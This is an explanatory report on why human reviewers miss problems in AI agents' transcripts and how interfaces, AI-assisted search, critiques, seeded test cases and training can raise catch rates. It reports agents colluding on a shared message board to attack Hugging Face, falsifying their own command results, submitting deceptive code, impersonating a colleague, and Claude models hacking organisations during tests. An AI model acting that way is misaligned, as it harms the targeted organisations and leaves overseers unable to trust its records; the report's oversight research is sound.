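Evaluators can also save time by reading only part of each transcript, such as the end. The end shows whether the agent succeeded, but the cause of a failure is often much earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and about two-thirds of the run then passed before the failure became visible.

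In one transcript, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An evaluator who reads only the end of the transcript sees an agent waiting for an answer and misses the name change and the misdirected message, the only two of its 98 actions that affected anything outside the agent.

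In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the study didn't test whether human readers would find it. An AI model annotated the records and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. The researchers left out seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters each because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". A person reading 240 words a minute would need over two hours to read a transcript of that length.

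Wang and colleagues also found a failure that earlier human labels had left out. They searched the text of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a five-agent system. In 26 of these runs, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The human labellers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 26. They may have noticed the crash but had nowhere to record it, because each label had room only for an agent and a step.

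### Choosing what to read after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

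The three investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a person would need about 52 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If each had read for twelve hours a day, together they would have finished about four transcripts of one million tokens each. Reading only the messages, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 175 hours, and many made little sense to a reader who didn't know what their authors were doing.

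At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To check how much this search had missed, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to one of their transcripts. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some failed matches, the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

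The investigators could not have learned this from the 285 transcripts alone, however carefully they read them. They had to compare the transcripts with a separate record, the message board. An evaluator who receives transcripts selected by someone else usually has no such record.

OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the set included every ExploitGym run from the main week that mentioned the board's location. The investigators repeated the test with another 100 messages and found the likely author of 99. They estimate that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The rest was missing mostly because some transcripts ended early or had lost stretches when the software reset, so closer reading could not have found it.

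The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which is enough to put events in the wrong order.

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover. Wijk and colleagues give these as June 26 to July 13, though virtually all of the transcripts they reviewed came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

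Evaluators have a better chance of finding problems if they know where problems are likely. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Suppose the five problems in the earlier example were concentrated in the same way. An evaluator who took all 50 transcripts from the unsolved tasks would have about a 69% chance of opening a transcript that contains a problem and a 43% chance of catching a problem, compared with 23% and 12% for a random sample.

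OpenAI worked out this pattern only afterwards, but the benchmark's creators had already estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. An evaluator could therefore have guessed that agents given impossible tasks would be the most likely to cheat. But an evaluator who reads only those transcripts will miss problems that arise in ordinary tasks and can't estimate how common misbehaviour is overall. Reading a few transcripts chosen at random from the rest would help with both.

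### Letting AI models do the reading

The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve searches, and in each one the model went through every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that showed a certain behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rated them from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only selected passages from the transcripts, and an AI agent had picked most of those passages.

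Such a search can find things that sampling would probably miss. One sweep for agents that tried to warn a human about what was happening returned ten cases, of which three to six were genuine. In all of them, the agent considered giving a warning but didn't. If there were five such cases among 1,300 transcripts, a random sample of 30 would have had an 11% chance of including at least one. Early in the investigation, some searches covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

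The benefit of screening transcripts with a model depends on whether its instructions describe the right kind of problem. In the example of 1,000 transcripts with five problems, if the model flags 80% of the transcripts with a problem and 5% of the others, the evaluator has about 54 to read, roughly as many as before. If they notice half of the problems in these, their chance of catching at least one rises from 12% to 92%. But if the instructions describe a different kind of problem, the model may flag the five transcripts no more often than sound ones. The evaluator's chance is then 12% again, even though the model has processed every transcript.

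In the investigation, the first search for deception similarly missed agents that had falsified the recorded results of their own commands. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work and wrote a search specifically for tampering, which found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. These were obvious once someone looked at them. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" had apparently printed "SPOOFTEST". Even the specific search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful tampering might have left nothing to find, though the investigators think they would then have seen some intermediate attempts.

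People can also overlook something because they lack context. The investigators first took the word "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that organised much of the work and gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. More time with the same messages might not have helped them recognise this. Reid and colleagues list agents communicating in ways people can no longer follow as one of the risks of systems with many agents.

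### Checking the AI's analysis

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages would take about 35 hours to read, not counting the time needed to check claims against the transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. Two of these covered how the agents worked together. The third covered how they evaded security checks, and on that topic the report relies on examples from an earlier search of the 285 transcripts.

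Some of the analysis contained errors that were easy to miss. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Like the programmers who approved faulty Python functions, the investigators were reviewing finished work that looked plausible, and they expect it contains other errors they haven't caught.

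The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the AI agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer adds little protection if it shares the first one's bias. When the investigators had another AI agent review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it.

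Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some.

The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. But they had only days, and they say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in that time. Using AI, they could describe an attack by 700 agents, though with less confidence than they would have had about a smaller incident that people could check by hand.

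The investigators' account may also be somewhat gentler because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and because, they say, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when making some drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the removals they describe, OpenAI took out nothing important to them.

### Six runs out of 141,006

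Anthropic found incidents in its own evaluations by reviewing old records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six of them. The earliest incident happened in April.

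Ordinary sampling is unlikely to find six runs among so many. An evaluator who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance.

Willison says OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted the review. If Anthropic started that day and finished by July 30, it covered one run every five or six seconds, day and night, so software must have done most of the reviewing. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet. Reviewers who know what to look for find far more, as the neuroradiologists did when told which kind of lesion to expect. A search for signs of internet access could still miss other misbehaviour in the same transcripts.

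Missing records can't explain the delay of about three months, because the transcripts existed. Perhaps nobody had opened these six runs, or the available software searched for something else. Someone who did open one might have mistaken the real organisation's systems for part of the exercise, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to contain attacks. Only the last explanation involves someone seeing the evidence and failing to recognise it, so the delay doesn't show that anyone was inattentive.

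### Warning signs that people did see

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report helps to separate the misses from the failures to act:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages in June |
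| June 27 | Responders to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents shared a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
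| July 19–20 | Another alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

In June, software detected the activity and raised an alert. People investigated it, found the source and knew about the message board, but decided to let the run continue, so this was not a failure of attention. The chronology doesn't establish why they made that decision. They may have thought that aggressive behaviour was normal in a test of hacking skills, much as the physicians may have accepted a sentence about pupils because it sounded medical. They may also have lacked the authority to stop a research project, or underestimated what agents could do together.

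By July 5, some people at OpenAI had known about a message board for weeks, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of it or of how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may stop an experiment, which suggests that responsibility had been unclear.

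A gap in monitoring more likely explains what evaluators missed during the attack itself, from July 11 to 13. OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had focused it on employees' use of coding agents rather than research tests. The transcripts recorded the agents' plans in detail, but without an alert, someone would have had to pick the right transcripts from tens of thousands of runs while the tests were still under way.

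OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their cheating openly. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what had happened. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the system, and frequent false alarms could cause alert fatigue.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The responders in June had established that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to stop the run.

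## Which interface changes help reviewers notice problems?

Reviewers who get an alert that something may be wrong still have to find the problem in the agent's records. A better interface could show them the relevant passage, make its meaning clearer, or make it easier to stop or correct the agent. Researchers have mostly tested ways to help people find the passage.

### Lists of an agent's steps

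Agents usually show their work as a list of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people find errors with such lists and three alternatives. The three studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

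In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. The interface showed the agent's plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Among finished attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders and 5 of 10 tuna recipe collections were wrong. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts gave the wrong answer.

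In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants found the list repetitive and hard to return to after working on something else. But a clearer list would not have prevented every error. One person read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two.

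### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, the researchers designed three types of summary of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. They wrote all the summaries by hand, so the study did not test whether software can produce them.

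Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
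| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

Reviewers did best with the specification but took about two minutes longer. Each format was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect task difficulty. The times also include thinking aloud.

The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can make a mistake while following a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan can hide the step that went wrong. The specification instead drew people's attention to whether the answer met the request, and showed what the agent had failed to find. Some people found the specification hard to relate to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other formats.

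### Faster, but no more errors found

The third study combined the specification with the full record. When a participant clicked on a requirement, the interface scrolled to the relevant step and screenshot and highlighted the evidence. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could continue. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. Their averages imply the following counts:

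| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

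People caught errors about 15% faster with the new interface but did not catch any more of them. Accuracy rose slightly, entirely because people no longer rejected right answers. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the original interface, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. An organisation could have used the difference to choose which approvals to recheck.

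The ticks may have contributed to this. They were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks raised people's confidence. They also point out that participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, since few people would do that for an everyday request.

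### What highlighting does to the rest of the page

Participants liked the highlighted passages, and one said they might have missed a detail without them. Radiologists have for years used computer-aided detection software, which similarly marks places on a scan that might contain an abnormality. The marks help radiologists see abnormalities sooner, but can draw attention away from those the software has missed.

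Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, studied how CAD marks affect visual search in 47 people who were not trained radiologists. People were more likely to miss a target when a red circle marked something harmless elsewhere, and they looked at less of the display when marks were present. Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, quotes the researchers as saying that the benefit for marked targets "was roughly balanced by the cost" for unmarked ones.

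The harm depends on how much people trust the marks. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), 163 people looked for a T among L's on a background that resembled breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. A second group saw a red circle around the T in 75% of the displays that had one, and a third group saw it there in 25%. In the rest, the circle surrounded an L.

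| | No marks | Marks usually right | Marks usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Found when the mark was on the target | – | 89% | 84% |
| Found when the mark was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |

People who saw reliable marks found far fewer of the unmarked targets than people without marks, while those who saw unreliable marks searched the rest of the display about as well as people without marks. Making a highlighting tool more reliable may therefore make reviewers worse at finding the problems it still misses.

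In this experiment, people found 89% of marked targets and 42% of unmarked ones, compared with 63% when nothing was marked. At these rates, marks improve the overall rate if they cover more than about 45% of targets, but reviewers miss more of the targets left unmarked. Suppose a tool highlights passwords and deletion commands in an agent's log but never highlights false statements to customers. Reviewers would catch more leaked passwords, but their catch rate for the false statements would fall from 63% to 42%. A company that tested the tool only on passwords would not detect this drop.

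The experiment may make the marks look somewhat more helpful than they are in practice. In the two groups with marks, a display without a circle never contained a target, so people could learn to reject those displays quickly. With real software, some images that contain an abnormality have no marks.

### One reader who relied on the boxes

A small recent study included such cases. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, to imitate software that finds 80% of lesions. Converting the published percentages into counts gives:

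| | Marked lesions found, without boxes | Marked lesions found, with boxes | Unmarked lesions found, without boxes | Unmarked lesions found, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 of 96 | 80 of 96 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 of 96 | 95 of 96 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With boxes, the second radiologist found 16 more marked lesions and 14 fewer unmarked ones, so the total hardly changed. The other two found more of both kinds. A sample of three is too small to show how common either response is, but averaging their results would have hidden the second radiologist's reliance on the boxes.

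When the boxes correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than without them, but took 4.9 seconds longer overall and looked at more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate. The radiologists always read with the boxes first, so practice may have made them faster when they read without them.

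### Showing the marks later

A simple remedy is to hide the computer's marks until people have searched the image themselves. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with 20 people who had no previous training in reading mammograms. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. People missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were shown from the start and 21% when they appeared after the person's first answer, with no reliable change in false alarms.

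The delay helped most when the mark was in the wrong place. Kunar thinks it more likely that people trusted the software to have spotted something they had missed than that they searched more carefully, as their second look took only about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. People only had to say whether a cancer was present, so some may have given the right answer while reacting to the wrong spot. The delay made people slightly less accurate when the mark was right. They then missed 11% of the cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

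In another experiment, people missed 32% of the cancers when the marks were optional, compared with 26% when the marks were always shown, although they also raised fewer false alarms. They could ask for the marks after their first answer, but did so for only 34% of the images. People who have overlooked a cancer have no particular reason to ask for help with that image.

Kunar also describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who expected marks to appear later looked at less of the image on their first search. Kunar's participants still did better when the marks were delayed, but each condition lasted only about two hours. Someone who reviews agents' work for months might gradually come to treat the first search as a formality.

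A review tool could hide an agent's summary and any warnings until the reviewer has read the work. This would suit a short approval request, but for a transcript that takes two hours to read, it would remove most of the time saving the summary offers.

### Searching and comparing records

A search tool lets reviewers decide what to look for instead of relying on a summary writer's view of what matters. If the tool uses a language model, reviewers can describe a behaviour, such as "the agent used a price it could not confirm", and get back the passages that seem to match. This helps them see relevant evidence, but they still have to judge whether a match is a real problem. The tool also helps little with problems they haven't thought of. In the Hugging Face investigation, the search for deception missed agents that had falsified the results of their own commands.

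Three participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues thought that searching the record in ordinary language could be useful. Another worried that the model might misunderstand the question and add more ambiguity. Linking each result to the original step would at least let the reviewer check it. For summaries, Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing the agent's account with the raw log of its actions. This could have exposed the claim about three items in the cart, if the log recorded what the website did and not just what the agent reported.

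Reviewers often need to compare two versions of something, such as a file before and after an agent edited it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists compared a new mammogram with one taken two or three years earlier. They were about 15% faster and 6% more accurate when they could switch between the two images in the same place on the screen than when they saw them side by side, apparently because they moved their eyes less. Code editors that highlight changed lines also make versions easier to compare, but they draw attention to the changes, and a fault may lie in an unchanged function that no longer works with the new code.

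Software could also remind reviewers of what they have skipped, though the evidence from eye tracking is mixed. The same review reports that radiologists benefited when researchers pointed out places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. But *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports that the feedback it tested did not help. A log viewer that listed unopened files might prevent some search failures, but it would not help a reviewer who opened the right file and failed to recognise the fault.

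### Critiques written by AI

A highlight only shows reviewers where to look, while an AI-written critique also explains what may be wrong. A second model reads the work and describes each suspected fault, such as a billing function that never subtracts refunds. Critiques can therefore help reviewers recognise problems as well as see them.

Most of the Python programmers who missed a silent defect never produced evidence that could have revealed it. A critique that named the right test could have helped them, but general advice to test more would probably have added little because many had already run general checks.

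Critiques take time to check, and some will be wrong. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions, and 50 have a defect. A critic finds a fault in 40 of the defective functions and wrongly criticises 190 of the 950 sound ones. A reviewer who took three minutes to check each criticised function would spend 11.5 hours, including 9.5 hours on false complaints.

Critiques could also make people less likely to report defects in the functions that the critic passed. Imagine a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few errors as possible and judges the code independently of the critic. The formula for the best cut-off gives:

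| | Share with a defect | Defects the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 functions, without a critic | 5% | 68% |
| The 230 criticised functions | 17% | 41% |
| The 770 other functions | 1.3% | 88% |

With the critic's help, the reviewer catches about 25 of the 50 defects instead of 16. But of the ten defects the critic missed, the reviewer catches only about one, compared with three when working alone. The reviewer is still attentive and diligent, but defects are rarer in the functions the critic has passed, so it makes sense to want more evidence before reporting one. Something similar may explain part of the downside of highlighting.

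The total still improves, so critiques would be worth having in this example. The danger is in treating the reviewer as an independent check on what the critic missed. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations can be wrong and can anchor people's judgement. In the pathology experiment, for example, experts sometimes gave up a correct judgement after seeing the AI's estimate. A critic built on the same model as the agent may also misunderstand the task in the same way and approve code that needs a second opinion.

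### Making people commit to a judgement

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to think before proceeding. Mitchell and colleagues propose several versions for AI agents. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or decide whether to see it at all. At high-stakes moments, the interface could prompt reviewers to state what assumption their approval depends on. It could also require explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step.

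These measures mainly help people recognise a problem already in front of them. For example, a reviewer who has to name the server that holds the "old_data" folder can't answer without reading the path.

Mitchell and colleagues use earlier research to argue for these measures and did not test them on agents. The puzzles about sick aliens give some idea of how such measures affect reviewers. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion repeated fewer of its flawed answers than people who saw it first, but they took about a third longer.

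If a reviewer answers 100 approval requests an hour, spending an extra ten seconds on each would take 17 minutes of that hour. If the reviewer previously needed 20 seconds per request, the average request would also wait about six times as long before the reviewer got to it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users may well switch off the extra questions if they can.

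Cognitive forcing could become routine. Someone who must explain every approval may soon type "tests passed" each time, just as people get used to clicking "approve". A question is harder to answer by habit if the answer changes with each request, but a reviewer can still copy the server's name from the screen without considering whether it is the right server. Asking only about risky actions would reduce both the burden and the repetition, but the software would have to recognise which actions are risky. The experiments described here were too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

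An interface can also make it easier to act on a doubt. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or refusing. They also wanted to go back to the step with an error, correct it and let the agent continue from there. Reviewers who can object only by stopping the whole task have a strong reason to ignore a mild suspicion.

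### Showing what the tests did not cover

When an agent reports that all tests have passed, the reviewer learns nothing about the requirements that nobody tested. A display could list each requirement beside the test that covers it. For the billing function, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Add approved charges | Passed |
| Leave out cancelled charges | Passed |
| Subtract refunds | No test |

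A reviewer who saw the last row would know what to try next, so the display could help people like the programmers who missed a defect. It might also make them less confident in code that had passed only a few tests.

None of the experiments discussed here tested this proposal. The closest thing they tested was the specification with yellow question marks and a list of assumptions. One participant in the second study praised that format for showing what the agent seemed unable to find, and another suggested highlighting the requirements that the agent had not verified. But the specification covered what the agent had established while answering a question, not which parts of a program its tests had exercised.

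A general warning is unlikely to be enough. The programmers knew from their instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, and they still missed most of the silent defects. Reviewers can check an untested requirement if the interface names it, but with a general warning they first have to work out what might be missing.

The main difficulty is that an agent that misinterprets the task will probably repeat the error in its list of requirements. An agent that overlooks refunds will leave out that row, and the display will show a complete column of passes. In the third study of Magentic-UI, two participants worried that a short list of assumptions meant the overview was missing something. A list taken from the customer's original request would be safer, although requests are often incomplete too.

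The word "passed" can also mislead, because a test of one cancelled charge may pass even though the function fails when a member has two. Researchers could test whether such a display helps by giving programmers the same faulty functions with and without it. They would need to include some defects that the list doesn't reveal, because people might look less carefully for those after seeing ticks down the rest of the list.

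## Which staffing and process changes raise the catch rate?

A good display does little for reviewers who haven't seen a real problem in weeks and no longer expect one. Their employer can choose which cases they practise on and get feedback about, even though it can't make the agents fail more often.

### Practising on more problems than the work contains

Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. As in the earlier experiments with students, the task was to pick out cancerous "blast" cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned immediately whether they had labelled these correctly. Their scores on these images decided who won. The other two-thirds represented the real work. Participants got no feedback on them, and 20% were blasts.

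In some contests, 20% of the feedback images were also blasts, and in others 50% were. Because feedback images made up a third of the total, the 50% rate raised the share of blasts among all the images a person saw from 20% to 30%. Some people answered yes or no, and others used a slider to say how likely a blast was.

When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The paper gives the rates for the 50% condition only in a plot, but describes the two kinds of error as much more evenly balanced. So the extra practice seems mainly to have loosened people's criterion for calling a cell a blast, which helps if a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

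Epping and colleagues advise organisations to keep two sets of cases with known answers. The set used to measure performance should contain problems as rarely as the real work does, while the set used for training can contain more. A catch rate measured on the training set would probably be higher than the rate in real work.

### Correcting people's probabilities

A probability contains more information than a yes or no, and an organisation can correct it if people's estimates are consistently too low. This is recalibration. Epping and colleagues used the formula:

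ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. Changing β moves all the estimates up or down, and changing α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the images with known answers, then applied them to the rest. With an α of 1 and a β of 1.7, for example, an estimate of 36% becomes 75%. The group estimates needed a correction of about that size, because roughly three-quarters of the images that one set of averages put between 29% and 43% were blasts.

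The researchers combined nine people's answers for each image and counted it as a blast if the result was above 50%. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, the groups missed:

| How the nine answers were combined | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 28% |
| Probabilities corrected for each person, then averaged | About 55% |
| The same averages, corrected again for the group | About 9% |

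The last method raised false alarms on only about 3% of the other cells.

Correcting each person's estimates raised individual misses to 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few known images for a stable correction. But signal detection theory predicts almost the same result even if the correction was stable. People who miss 37.5% of blasts and raise false alarms on 12.5% of other cells have a d′ of about 1.5. If 20% of cells are blasts, the cut-off that gives these people the fewest errors makes them miss 58% of the blasts. The correction may therefore have worked as intended, since someone with limited skill can rarely be more than 50% sure of a rare event. An organisation that cares more about misses could recheck every cell given more than a 20% chance of being a blast, instead of using a 50% cut-off.

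The correction for the group helps because averaging discards evidence. If nine people each have a partly separate reason to suspect a cell, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but the average of their estimates is no higher than a typical individual estimate.

For transcript review, there would have to be enough known cases, and they would have to resemble the problems that reviewers still need to find. The experiment drew both kinds of image from one collection, but nobody has labelled examples of a failure that no agent has yet produced. Participants had to label at least 200 images to qualify for a prize, and a reviewer who reads 30 transcripts a day would need almost seven days to read 200. Nine readers for each transcript would be too expensive for most organisations. The method looks more practical for short outputs and for problems that experts can define clearly.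 Two of the researchers also worked for Centaur Labs, which runs DiagnosUs.

### Planting known problems

A seeded test case is a known problem placed among real items to measure whether reviewers catch it. Airports seed test cases with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who presses the alarm button learns that the threat was fictional and then checks the bag again without the added image. The software also records and reports misses.

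Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Each screener needed about 100 tests before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. The recommended minimum for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, is 80%, which took 214 tests on average.

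At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. If a company planted problems at a similar rate, someone who answers 100 approval requests an hour would see 100 planted problems in about 34 hours of work. Someone who reads 30 transcripts a day would need more than five months, so for transcripts the company would do better to measure the team as a whole.

Auditors also tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of them. Screeners who did well on projected threats also did better on the real ones. However, they detected projected threats more often than real ones, so scores on projected threats are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through. The scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would get full marks.

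Some projected threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, found that threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but that without them the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

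Bad test cases could mislead more in text, where an absurd line like the *Doctor Who* quote stands out far more than a plausible one. A planted line in an agent's log also has to be consistent with the rest of the log. If the log says the agent exported a customer table but no later file listing contains the export, reviewers may learn to look for inconsistencies that real problems don't have.

Seeded cases may help people find problems as well as measure whether they do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that mixing in known targets, with feedback, reliably reduced misses of rare ones. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and the results suggest that the known targets must share features with the real ones. If so, planting leaked passwords would do little to help a reviewer notice a deleted backup. *Individual differences predict low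 prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

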